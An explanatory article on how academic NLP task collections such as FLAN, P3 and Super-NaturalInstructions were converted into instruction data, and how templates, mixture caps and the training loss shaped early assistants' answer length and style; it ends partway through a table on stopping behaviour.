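# How academic NLP task collections shaped early AI assistants' idea of helpfulness

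## Academic benchmarks, instruction tuning and the first assistants

Academic task collections are sets of existing datasets from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers rewrote the datasets in a common format of instructions and answers so that one language model could train on all of them. The best-known collections are FLAN, from Google; P3, from an open research collaboration called BigScience; and Super-NaturalInstructions, which the Allen Institute for AI built with many outside contributors. Most of the datasets were originally built for narrower purposes, such as testing whether a program could answer a question about a paragraph or judge the sentiment of a film review.

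AI assistants such as ChatGPT also start from a language model and are trained on requests and answers. The older datasets may therefore have influenced how early assistants responded, for instance how long their answers were or which requests they declined. Whether they did depends a good deal on the assistant.

### What a benchmark contains

An NLP benchmark has inputs, a reference answer for each input, and an automatic metric that compares a system's output with the reference. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a benchmark that later researchers reused constantly. They paid online crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and collected 107,785 questions with answers. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text copied from the paragraph. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" the reference answer is "gravity". The researchers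 told workers to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question. They chose spans partly for convenience, and describe easier scoring as an important benefit of spans over free-form answers.

Four metrics come up repeatedly. The definitions of exact match and F1 here follow *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020).

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the system gives the right label or picks the right option.
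- Exact match is the share of outputs that equal at least one reference answer, usually after light normalization such as dropping punctuation.
- F1 measures how many words the output and the reference have in common, ignoring their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the output).
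- ROUGE is a family of overlap scores from research on summarization. The common variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

A system that answers the rain question with "Precipitation falls because of gravity" gets an exact match score of 0, even though the sentence is correct and many people would prefer it to a bare noun. One of its five words is in the reference answer, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 1/3. The single word "gravity" scores 1 on both exact match and F1. This is fair enough for a reading test, which is meant to check whether the system found the right place in the paragraph.

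SQuAD's short answers are typical of question-answering datasets. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) listed the average length of the reference answers in 20 such datasets, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The yes/no dataset BoolQ averages 1 token, SQuAD 3, and NarrativeQA, whose answers people wrote in their own words, about 6. Only PIQA averages more than 7.

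### Base models and two ways of training them further

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. It can do a surprising range of tasks if the prompt contains a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), but it does worse when the prompt contains only a request (zero-shot prompting). Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, had this weakness on reading comprehension and question answering. They suggest that a request without examples is too unlike the text the model saw in training.

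Their remedy was instruction tuning, which further trains a base model on pairs of instructions and desired answers, called targets, so that it becomes more likely to produce the target when given the instruction. To check that the model had learned something general, they tested it on held-out tasks, which were kinds of task excluded from training. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the difference. Models trained on the same inputs and targets without the natural-language instructions did substantially worse on held-out tasks, so practice on many tasks alone could not explain the gain.

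Preference training instead uses people's rankings of several outputs for the same request, and pushes the model towards the kind they rank higher. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these rankings and then scores outputs in place of people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3, first on demonstration answers written by people and then on rankings.

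In instruction tuning, each training example has one target answer, which the model learns to imitate. If the target is one word long, the model learns to produce one word, and nothing in the data indicates that a reader might have liked an explanation. Rankings apply to whole answers, so they can carry information about other aspects of helpfulness, such as length, tone, or whether the model should have answered at all.

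### The collections and their sizes

Pooling datasets was awkward as long as each task needed its own output format. In 2018, researchers usually added a small layer to a pretrained model for each task to convert the model's internal activations into numbered class labels. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, replaced this method with a Google model called T5, which took text as input and produced text as output for every task. For classification, the model generated a single word, such as "entailment". They even converted similarity scores between 1 and 5 to text, rounding each score to the nearest 0.2 and training the model to write out the digits, such as "2.6". One model with one training procedure could now handle any mixture of tasks, though each input still needed a short prefix identifying its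 task.

UnifiedQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped T5's task prefixes. Khashabi and colleagues trained T5 on eight question-answering datasets in four formats, and the model had to infer from the question whether to copy a span, choose an option or answer yes or no. It performed about as well as eight models each trained on one dataset.

The next step was to describe the task in words. The makers of crowdsourced datasets had already written good descriptions as instructions for their workers, and Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected these from nine datasets to create Natural Instructions, which they present in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. Later that year, researchers working on Google's FLAN and BigScience's P3 instead wrote new instructions for existing datasets, using templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for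 the contents of each record. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) report in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote P3's 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Their model T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size.

The collections of 2022 were far larger. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) contains 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Google combined its own earlier collection with others to make Flan 2022, and Meta similarly built *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin et al., 2022) from eight earlier collections. The figures below come from a timeline in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023).

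| Release | Collection | Tasks | Also in Flan 2022 | Examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA | 46 | 46 | 750,000 | UnifiedQA |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | 61 | 61 | 620,000 | a version of BART |
| September 2021 | Flan 2021 | 62 | 62 | 4.4 million | FLAN |
| October 2021 | P3 | 62 | 62 | 12 million | T0 |
| April 2022 | Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | 1,556 | 5 million | Tk-Instruct |
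| October 2022 | Flan 2022 | 1,836 | – | 15 million | Flan-T5, Flan-PaLM |
| December 2022 | OPT-IML Bench | 2,207 | about 2,067 | 18 million | OPT-IML |

These numbers are estimates, and some differ from those in the original papers. Mishra and colleagues count 193,000 examples in Natural Instructions, less than a third of the figure in the timeline. The row for P3 covers only the 62 datasets used in the T0 experiments.

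The word "task" is also loosely defined. Mishra and colleagues split each set of worker instructions into its smallest steps, so the science-question dataset QASC became six tasks, including writing a question, answering it and making up a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also accepted such intermediate steps, along with small synthetic exercises like finding the longest palindrome in a string. Some, but not all, of the increase from 62 tasks to more than 1,600 comes from dividing the same material into smaller parts.

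Much of the rest of the overlap exists because newer collections absorbed older ones. Flan 2022 contains Flan 2021, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, plus some extra data for reasoning, dialogue and programming. SQuAD is in almost all of the collections that went into OPT-IML. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks, 2,067 out of 2,207, are also in Flan 2022. They count a dataset again each time a different source collection includes it, which is how 2,067 tasks can fit into Flan 2022's 1,836. The total of 2,207 is likewise the sum of the task counts of OPT-IML's sources, while Iyer and colleagues put the merged set at 1,991. The percentage is therefore imprecise, but the overlap is clearly very large.

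Similar findings about Flan 2022 and OPT-IML come from different base models and laboratories, but from mostly the same datasets. If those datasets share a bias, such as one towards very short answers, it will affect both findings, and their agreement will be weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Why researchers reused old datasets

The most obvious reason to reuse existing datasets was that it saved work. Wei and colleagues write that creating many tasks from scratch "would be resource-intensive", so they transformed datasets that were already public. Even reuse took work. Mishra and colleagues report that curating a task for Natural Instructions took about 5 to 34 hours, although they started from the original instructions and answers. Wang (2025), a lead author of Super-NaturalInstructions, adds in the dissertation *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*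 that writing new instruction data requires creativity to think of the tasks and expertise to solve them.

Most researchers also could not use the alternative, demonstrations and rankings collected from people, because the companies that gathered this data mostly kept it private. Wang and colleagues complain that this made the role of training data in InstructGPT's success hard to study, and they present their public collection partly as a remedy. Longpre and colleagues say they left human feedback out of the Flan experiments because such datasets were far less available and might suit only the model they were collected for.

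The researchers who built these collections wanted a model that could do an unfamiliar task from the instruction alone, and they designed their tests to measure that. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster. Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task. One was natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which they chose because most people can do it without training. They scored their held-out datasets by accuracy, while Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still be bad at conversation.

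The researchers had not set out to measure conversation, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. The two aims also overlapped somewhat. By 2023, Longpre and colleagues described instruction tuning as a way to make models more useful in "interactive dialog". They cited earlier Google results in which people preferred the responses of instruction-tuned models on open-ended tasks, even though the tuning used no human feedback. But the datasets had not changed to suit this goal. Looking back on Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang notes that its tasks are "still skewed to short responses" and suspects that this reflects the tasks the field had available.

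### Which assistants the evidence concerns

"Early assistants" can mean three quite different kinds of model, and the case that the task collections influenced them is stronger for some than for others.

Research models such as T0, FLAN, Tk-Instruct, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML got their instruction tuning entirely or almost entirely from academic task collections. The causal evidence is strongest for these models because the data are largely public and researchers can train the same base model with and without a given ingredient. It is less certain that these models count as assistants. Wang and colleagues report that Tk-Instruct beat the much larger InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 held-out English tasks, but that score does not measure whether users got the help they wanted.

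The open chat models of 2023 are closer to what most people mean by an assistant. Several new kinds of training data appeared that spring, and NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes the main ones: Alpaca, 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model; some 70,000 ShareGPT conversations that users had shared online; and human-written sets such as Dolly and OpenAssistant. Some developers trained on these alone. Others mixed them with the academic collections, notably the makers of Tülu, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Because the contents of such a mixture are known, ablations can show what the academic tasks added to a model that was also trained on conversations. However, many of those conversations contain ChatGPT's replies, so an open chat model may have picked up part of its manner from a commercial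 product.

Most people who used early assistants used commercial ones, such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. What their developers have published about the early versions suggests that their behaviour came mainly from human demonstrations and rankings. Wang and colleagues list InstructGPT's 14,378 instructions beside the academic collections in a comparison table, and it is the only entry they mark as not public. Outsiders therefore cannot retrain the model without part of its data to see what that part contributed. OpenAI did train versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0 data, but only as baselines for InstructGPT. That comparison shows how the academic tasks differed from users' requests, but it does not show that InstructGPT learned from those tasks. Any influence of the collections on commercial assistants must therefore be inferred from the open models, and the inference is weaker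 the more a company relied on its own data.

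## Turning a labelled dataset into instructions and answers

A record in a labelled dataset is a small set of named fields. In natural language inference, these are usually a premise, a hypothesis, and a label that marks whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. None of these is a request, and the label is often just a number, which would make a poor reply. An input template turns the fields into a request, and a target template turns the label into the words the model learns to produce.

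In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues give an example from P3. The input template is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The target template maps each label to a word from a short list attached to the prompt, with "yes" for 0 (entailment), "maybe" for 1 (neutral) and "no" for 2 (contradiction). Once someone has written the two templates, a program can apply them to every record.

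### One pair of sentences in three formats

Wei and colleagues wrote the same pair of sentences in the styles of T5, GPT-3 and FLAN. The pair is tagged as CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset. Sentence A is "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson." Sentence B is "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties."

| Style | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| T5 | cb hypothesis: A premise: B |
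| GPT-3 | A question: B true, false, or neither? answer: |
| FLAN | Premise: A Hypothesis: B Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

The T5 version is little more than a tag. The model learns during training what to do when an input starts with "cb", so a tag for an unfamiliar dataset would be useless. The GPT-3 version imitates text that might appear in a base model's training data, such as a quiz with the last answer missing, so that the most likely continuation is the answer. The FLAN version is close to how someone would write the request to a person.

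An instruction can be a bad prompt for a base model because the model may continue the text instead of doing the task. When Wei and colleagues gave FLAN's base model the sentence "The dog runs" and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

The T5 version labels A the hypothesis and the FLAN version labels it the premise. This is presumably a mistake in an appendix, but one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true, so a template with its slots swapped could attach wrong answers to examples throughout a dataset.

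Wei and colleagues print a target for another CommitmentBank record, though not for this pair. In that record, a speaker describes riding an exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The model must decide whether we can conclude that "she really enjoys it", choosing from a list of three permitted answers, and the target is "No".

### A citizenship question and a news summary

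FLAN turns reading comprehension records into instructions the same way. In one record from the yes/no dataset BoolQ, the passage lists four routes to Canadian citizenship: birth in Canada, birth to a Canadian parent, naturalization and adoption. FLAN's instruction is "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?" and the target answer is "no". The grammar breaks in the middle because the first four words come from the template and the rest from the record.

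Someone with a Canadian grandfather would probably want more than a yes or no. According to the passage, citizenship by descent comes through a parent, and naturalization is a separate route that might still be open. A good answer could have used both facts, but the record contains only a yes/no label, so the target is one word.

FLAN's version of another reading dataset, MultiRC, trains the model to judge a proposed answer rather than write one. The input contains a passage, the question "How big were the glaciers?" and the proposed answer "One mile". The target is "yes", meaning that the answer is correct.

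XSum is a summarization dataset that pairs news articles with very short summaries. An invented record of this kind might pair a 400-word article about a town council closing a footbridge with the summary "A footbridge has closed after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." One template might put "Summarize this article:" before the text, another might put "What happened, in one sentence?" after it, and a third might ask for "the main points". All three would have the same one-sentence target, although "the main points" suggests more than one point to most readers.

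FLAN's summarization cluster has eleven datasets, and in one of them the "summary" is the subject line of an email. Wei and colleagues note that the average input in most summarization datasets is longer than FLAN's limit of 1,024 tokens. They trained on these datasets but did not test summarization. Some of the target summaries therefore presumably covered passages that the model never received.

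### Ten templates per dataset

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand, and their program picked one at random for each example. They wrote separate sets even for similar datasets, because a question about a film review does not quite fit a Yelp review. The instructions are short, averaging 8.2 words by Wang and colleagues' count.

The ten templates per dataset were meant to stop the model from overfitting to one phrasing. But when Wei and colleagues compared training with one, four and ten templates per dataset, the number had a negligible effect with one dataset in each cluster of tasks and no effect with four. Going from one dataset per cluster to four, by contrast, improved average performance on held-out tasks by almost 10%.

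Sanh and colleagues found the opposite for T0. More prompts per dataset consistently raised its median score on held-out tasks and made it less sensitive to wording. The two models differ in several ways that could explain this. FLAN has 137 billion parameters and T0 has 11 billion, and Wei and colleagues speculate that very large models do not easily overfit to a single task. P3's contributors may also have written more varied prompts. Paraphrasing the request adds variety with little effort, but its value seems to depend on the model.

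Up to three of FLAN's ten templates "turned the task around". For a sentiment dataset, the ordinary template supplies a film review and the target is "positive" or "negative", while a turned-around template asks for a review and the target is the review itself. P3 also has such prompts, including some that supply a summary and ask for the document. Sanh and colleagues used them in training but not in evaluation, because the original metrics and baselines no longer applied.

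Longpre and colleagues call this input inversion and measured its effect on a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters. Without it, the zero-shot score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, fell from 50.3 to 41.7. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the score fell from 26.2 to 18.4. The average on tasks the model had trained on stayed at 73.8.

These losses are large, especially since the older collections inside Flan 2022 already contained some inverted tasks. Longpre and colleagues added new inversions only for the dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning data, at a rate of three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones, so their ablation appears to measure only those additions. It is good evidence that a wider range of requests helps a model with unfamiliar tasks, even when the requests all come from the same records. Because an MMLU answer is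 a choice from a list, the result isn't evidence of better writing.

Inverted examples can also require details that the input doesn't contain. If the model receives the one-sentence summary about the footbridge and has to produce the article, it can match the target only by guessing the name of the town, the date and the engineer's comments. The benchmarks in this ablation do not measure whether such examples make a model more likely to invent details elsewhere.

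### Listing the permitted answers

Free text is inconvenient for classification because a model might express agreement as "yes", "it does" or "correct" when only "yes" is scored as right. The usual solution was rank classification, which OpenAI had used for GPT-3. This method computes the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer and takes the most probable one as the prediction.

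Wei and colleagues point out that rank classification can go wrong when a model spreads its probability over several ways of giving the same answer. Suppose the model gives 0.25 to "yes", 0.20 to "it does", 0.15 to "correct" and 0.30 to "no". The affirmative answers add up to 0.60, but rank classification compares only "yes" with "no", so it selects "no".

To fix this, they added the word OPTIONS and a list of labels to the end of each classification input to show the model which answers were allowed. In the exercise-bike example, the list was "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say".

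Some independent evidence suggests that listing the answer choices in a prompt helps. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tried 95 prompts on eight datasets with the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 and ranked them by accuracy. Prompts that listed the choices had a median rank of about 33, against 52 for those that did not (lower is better). Prompts that set the choices out as clearly separate items had a median rank of about 22. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the ones with choices varied widely, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

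Orlanski's other main result is that the best prompts for seven of the eight datasets had been written for a different task. On RTE, an inference dataset, prompts from a mathematics dataset reached a median accuracy of 73%, while RTE's own prompts reached 61%. A model that relied on the meaning of its instructions should do best with prompts written for the task it is given.

The list of options suits a benchmark better than a conversation, since people rarely attach acceptable replies to their questions. The Flan 2022 templates were less rigid and sometimes omitted the options. Longpre and colleagues report that this and other formatting changes repeatedly improved performance, though they ran no dedicated experiment to test them.

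### Contributed prompts and full definitions

P3's organizers had, and wanted, little control over style. They asked contributors for grammatical prompts that a fluent English speaker new to the task could understand, and otherwise encouraged variety. They also removed prompts that required counting or numerical indexing, so a model that has to find an answer in a passage copies out the words instead of giving their position.

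Contributors to P3 could also choose the answer words. For a dataset of paired questions, one prompt uses "Duplicates" and "Not duplicates", while another could use "yes" and "no". The template can change the wording of the target but not the label it expresses.

Super-NaturalInstructions instead gives each task one careful definition, averaging 56.6 words, which is meant to be complete enough for an ordinary reader to do the task. As with Natural Instructions, contributors could draw on the instructions originally given to crowdworkers, and reviewers usually sent a task back several times before accepting it. The definition is followed by an average of 2.8 positive examples, which pair an input with a correct output, and 2.4 negative examples, which pair an input with a wrong one. Each example has a short explanation of why the output is right or wrong.

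Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different parts of this schema and tested each on unseen English tasks in the same format.

| Parts of the instruction | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Dataset name and task category only | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two positive examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and two positive examples | 54.3 |
| The same, plus two negative examples | 54.3 |
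| The same, plus explanations | 52.6 |

The definition and the positive examples clearly account for most of the gain in score. Wang and colleagues write that negative examples "help a little bit", but in this comparison they leave the score unchanged, and adding explanations lowers it. They suggest that larger models might benefit more. By default, Tk-Instruct was trained on the definition and two positive examples, with no negative examples or explanations. Even if explanations had been included, they would have been part of the instruction, so the model would not have been trained to write them.

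The same experiments show that training can tie a model closely to one style of instruction. A model trained on two positive examples scored only 22.4 when it was given a definition instead, about half the score of a model trained on definitions. T0, which was trained on P3's shorter prompts, scored 32.3 on this benchmark, barely above its base model's 30.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt style was the reason.

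### Training without the instructions

The answers stay the same whatever the wording of the instructions, yet FLAN did substantially worse on held-out tasks when it was trained without instructions. Wei and colleagues trained two such versions. One received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." The other also received a label with the task and dataset name, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", before each input. The table gives the scores on held-out tasks.

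| Training format | Test format | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

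The model trained on bare inputs did worst, but the comparison is a little unfair because the test used instructions and its training did not. The last row avoids this mismatch by using dataset names in both training and testing, and the average is still about 8 points below that of the instruction-tuned model. Dataset names did better than instructions on inference, at 60.2 against 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CommitmentBank, whose test set has only 56 examples.

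Training on natural instructions evidently helps a model understand unfamiliar requests. This seems to conflict with Orlanski's finding that a prompt written for the wrong task often works better than one written for the right task. But the two results concern different models and tests, and they could both be true if a model gets the general form of a request from the prompt and much of the rest from the input.

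### Requests phrased in the negative

People often describe what they want by ruling something out, as in "which of these is not a mammal?" *Superfluous Instruction* (Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLAN's templates contain only positive instructions. A model trained on them is often asked to choose the correct ending of a story but never an incorrect one.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested whether models respond correctly when an instruction is reversed. They negated the prompts for nine datasets by hand, so that "Generate the correct answer to the following question" became "Generate the incorrect answer", and tested models with both versions on 300 items from each dataset. A model that understood the change would do well on both, but models that scored higher on the original prompts scored lower on the negated ones,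 and the average of the two stayed near 50%. The models mostly treated opposite requests as the same. Three 13-year-olds did the same exercise on a sample of the items, and even the best model's average was 31.3 points below theirs.

The larger T0, InstructGPT and base models did worse on the negated prompts than the smaller ones. The base models had never trained on instruction templates, so positive-only templates cannot be the original cause of the problem. Jang and colleagues conjecture that the text used to train base models favours the positive versions. It seems that the models already handled negation badly and the templates gave them no practice that might have corrected it. Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether the cause is a general weakness with negation or the imbalance in the templates.

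Jang and colleagues fine-tuned small models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, on negated prompts. The models improved on those prompts but got worse on the originals, leaving the average at about 50%. But the training used only negated prompts, which would teach a model to pick the wrong answer every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding negated instructions to the original ones would have solved the problem.

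Suzuki and colleagues also found that FLAN-trained models could perform worse when an instruction included a phrase that didn't change the task. They added "without generating unrelated text" to the instruction, then replaced "text" with nouns common in FLAN's templates, such as "questions" or "summaries". The average MMLU score of FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, fell from 53.1 with the standard instruction to 33.3 with these nouns. The score fell by 35 points with "questions" but only about 1 with "answers". A model with 3 billion parameters lost just 1.3 points on average.

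Suzuki and colleagues interpret the lost points as a sign of overfitting to words that the templates associate with particular tasks. Wei and colleagues describe a failure that looks similar, in which FLAN was asked to answer a question in Danish and instead translated the question into Danish. But Suzuki and colleagues scored by exact match, so some of the lost points may come from correct answers in the wrong form. All three of their models had also been trained on FLAN data, so they had no comparison model to show how much of the weakness came from the templates.

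### What a template cannot add

A template can only combine what is in the record with fixed words chosen by its writer. Ten templates give ten versions of the request but the same answer each time, except for templates that reverse the task. A writer could begin every target with "The answer is", but could not add the reason a particular answer is right unless the dataset had a field for it.

Clarifying questions are missing for the same reason. One of FLAN's examples, from the dataset Natural Questions, is "who is the girl in more than you know??" Several songs have that title, so a helpful person might ask which one is meant, but the target answer is just "Romi Van Renterghem." Caveats are nearly as rare. The label "It's impossible to say" lets a model decline to draw a conclusion, but gives it no way to explain what information is missing.

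Conversion also preserves mistakes. In the translation example that Wei and colleagues print, the English sentence is about Nordenham, the largest town in its district, but the German target is about a 30-metre drop in the land at Loyermoor. If the mismatch is in the dataset and not just in the paper, no template would have fixed it.

There are exceptions, all of which depend on what the source dataset contained. Flan 2022 includes chain-of-thought data, in which the target contains step-by-step reasoning. When Longpre and colleagues removed this data, the zero-shot score on reasoning tasks of this kind fell from 35.8 to 28.8, while the average on tasks seen in training hardly changed. The model had evidently learned something from written-out reasoning that it did not learn from short answers.

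The original FLAN mixture also had two datasets of conversational questions, CoQA and QuAC, and Flan 2022 added more dialogue. Many other targets were full sentences or longer, including translations, descriptions of structured data, and summaries of news stories. However, FLAN and T0 both limited targets to 256 tokens, or very roughly 200 English words, so even a turned-around template could not have taught either model to write the whole article about the footbridge.

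## How mixture weights and the training loss set answer length

Templates fix the answer to each instruction. How much a model learns from that answer depends on how often the dataset containing it comes up in training and which parts of each example count towards the loss, the error score that training reduces. Both choices can affect the length of the trained model's own answers.

### Examples-proportional mixing

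Datasets differ enormously in size. If developers pooled them all and drew examples at random, a few large ones would take up most of the training. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* gives English–French translation as a dataset big enough to crowd out most others. T5's developers therefore counted each dataset only up to a limit K, and called the method examples-proportional mixing. If dataset m contains eₘ examples, the chance that the next training example comes from it is

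rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

where the sum covers every dataset in the mixture.

Wei and colleagues used this formula for FLAN, with K set to 3,000. Suppose a mixture has two datasets, one with 30,000 examples and one with 2,500. The larger counts as 3,000 and the smaller as 2,500, so the larger supplies 3,000/5,500 of the training examples, or about 55%, and the smaller about 45%. Without the cap, the split would be 92% to 8%. Training can still draw on all 30,000 examples, but it uses each one only a tenth as often as an example from the smaller dataset.

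Separately, FLAN used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and discarded the rest. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, so the model processed about 246 million tokens of instructions and answers.

FLAN's cap of 3,000 is very low. *ExT5* (2021), which describes a version of T5 trained on 107 tasks, reports the same method with a cap of 300,000. At that level, the two datasets above would keep their 92% and 8% shares. With FLAN's cap, every dataset with at least 3,000 examples gets the same weight, so the datasets have nearly equal shares of the mixture.

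Equal shares did badly in the T5 experiments. The model scored 76.5 on SQuAD with equal shares and 80.4 with the best cap. The lowest cap tested was 65,536, more than twenty times FLAN's. But those experiments trained the model for much longer than FLAN and measured performance on tasks it had trained on. FLAN's developers cared about held-out tasks, so the T5 result doesn't show that they chose badly.

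Because the cap is low, the balance between short and long answers depends mainly on how many datasets of each kind researchers had built, and hardly at all on how many records those datasets contained. If a collection has twenty yes/no datasets and five summarization datasets, all above the cap, the model will train on four times as many one-word answers as summaries, even if the summarization datasets are far larger.

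### The loss and the end-of-answer token

Mixing rates count examples, but a language model learns token by token. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss penalizes it for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that introduced Tülu, computed the loss only on answers. Their formula amounts to

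L = −Σⱼ aⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability the model assigns it given the tokens before it. The factor aⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to an answer and 0 if it belongs to a prompt. Prompt tokens are still part of the model's input, but errors in predicting them don't add to the loss.

Each training answer ends with an end-of-answer token, which counts towards the loss like any other token in the answer. When the trained model generates this token, the software stops the response. The model therefore learns when to stop the same way it learns which words to use.

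The SQuAD question about rain has the one-word answer "gravity". A base model might give "gravity", treated as a single token, a probability of 0.6, and then give the end token only 0.1, because text rarely ends after one word. With natural logarithms, the loss would be 0.51 for the word and 2.30 for the ending, so most of the correction would train the model to stop. If the target were instead "gravity, which pulls the droplets down", the token after "gravity" would be a comma, and training would make the model less likely to stop there.

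An answer of n tokens contains n places where the model learns to continue and one where it learns to stop. If a model could not read its instructions, it would get the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in the data. With 70 one-token answers in every 100, it would stop after the first token 70% of the time. A real model reads the instruction, so it can learn to stop early after a yes/no question and to keep going when someone asks for a summary. Its response to a request unlike any in its training data depends on how far the habit of stopping early generalizes, which the training loss doesn't determine.

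### Shares of examples, tokens and endings

The Tülu paper includes a table of average prompt and answer lengths for a dozen datasets. "Flan V2" in the table is a sample of 100,000 examples from Google's Flan 2022 collection, and "CoT" consists of academic problems with written-out reasoning.

| Dataset | Average prompt | Average answer | Rounds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 355.7 | 31.2 | 1.0 |
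| Super-NaturalInstructions | 291.1 | 38.7 | 1.0 |
| CoT | 266.0 | 53.2 | 1.0 |
| Dolly | 118.1 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| Open Assistant | 34.8 | 212.5 | 1.6 |
| ShareGPT | 71.0 | 357.8 | 3.2 |

The figures in the original table are very probably tokens per answer, although the caption gives no unit. Wang and colleagues elsewhere attribute ShareGPT's good results partly to the high average number of tokens in its responses. A copy of the statistics script on Hugging Face, *get data stats*, also loads the LLaMA tokenizer and goes through each conversation message by message.

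An average ShareGPT answer is more than eleven times as long as an average Flan V2 answer. Flan V2's prompts, however, are five times as long as ShareGPT's, largely because so many academic tasks include a passage to read.

Tülu's developers simply joined datasets, so the paper's figures are enough to estimate how much of the training came from academic tasks. Their "human" mixture contains Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The full Tülu mixture adds ShareGPT and two sets of answers generated by OpenAI models, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca. The next table gives the combined share of Flan V2 and CoT, calculated from the paper's rounded averages.

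| Mixture | Share of examples | Share of answers | Share of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| Full Tülu | 41% | 23% | 4% |

The full mixture has about 225 million answer tokens. ShareGPT alone supplies 193 million of them, and the academic tasks supply a very small share. But every answer has exactly one ending, so the academic tasks supply about 23% of the examples of when to stop. They could therefore influence answer length more than their share of the tokens suggests. This is an inference from the loss formula, since none of the experiments below varies the endings separately from the rest of the training answers.

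The effect should also depend on how developers average the loss. In a batch with a one-word answer, which is two tokens long including its end token, and a 358-token answer, averaging over all 360 tokens gives each token the same weight. Averaging within each answer first, then across the two answers, gives each token a weight of 1/4 in the short answer and 1/716 in the long one, so the short answer's end token counts 179 times as much as the long answer's.

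Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *LongWriter* when they trained models to write very long texts. Averaging the loss within each answer gave worse results on tasks with long outputs, so they averaged it over all answer tokens together. The loss in the Tülu paper is a sum over tokens, which also gives every answer token equal weight.

### Evidence on stopping

The closest thing to a separate test of stopping is an experiment that involved no further training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, a base model, with three handwritten rules. The first made the end token steadily more likely as the response got longer, the second penalized repeated words, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, for example making "I" less likely.

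They compared the result with an instruction-tuned version of the same model by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge was a language model, and the scoring corrected for differences in answer length.

| Llama-2-7B with | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| No rules | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| All except the ending rule | 10.4% |
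| All except the repetition rule | 14.3% |
| All except the 15-token rule | 16.3% |

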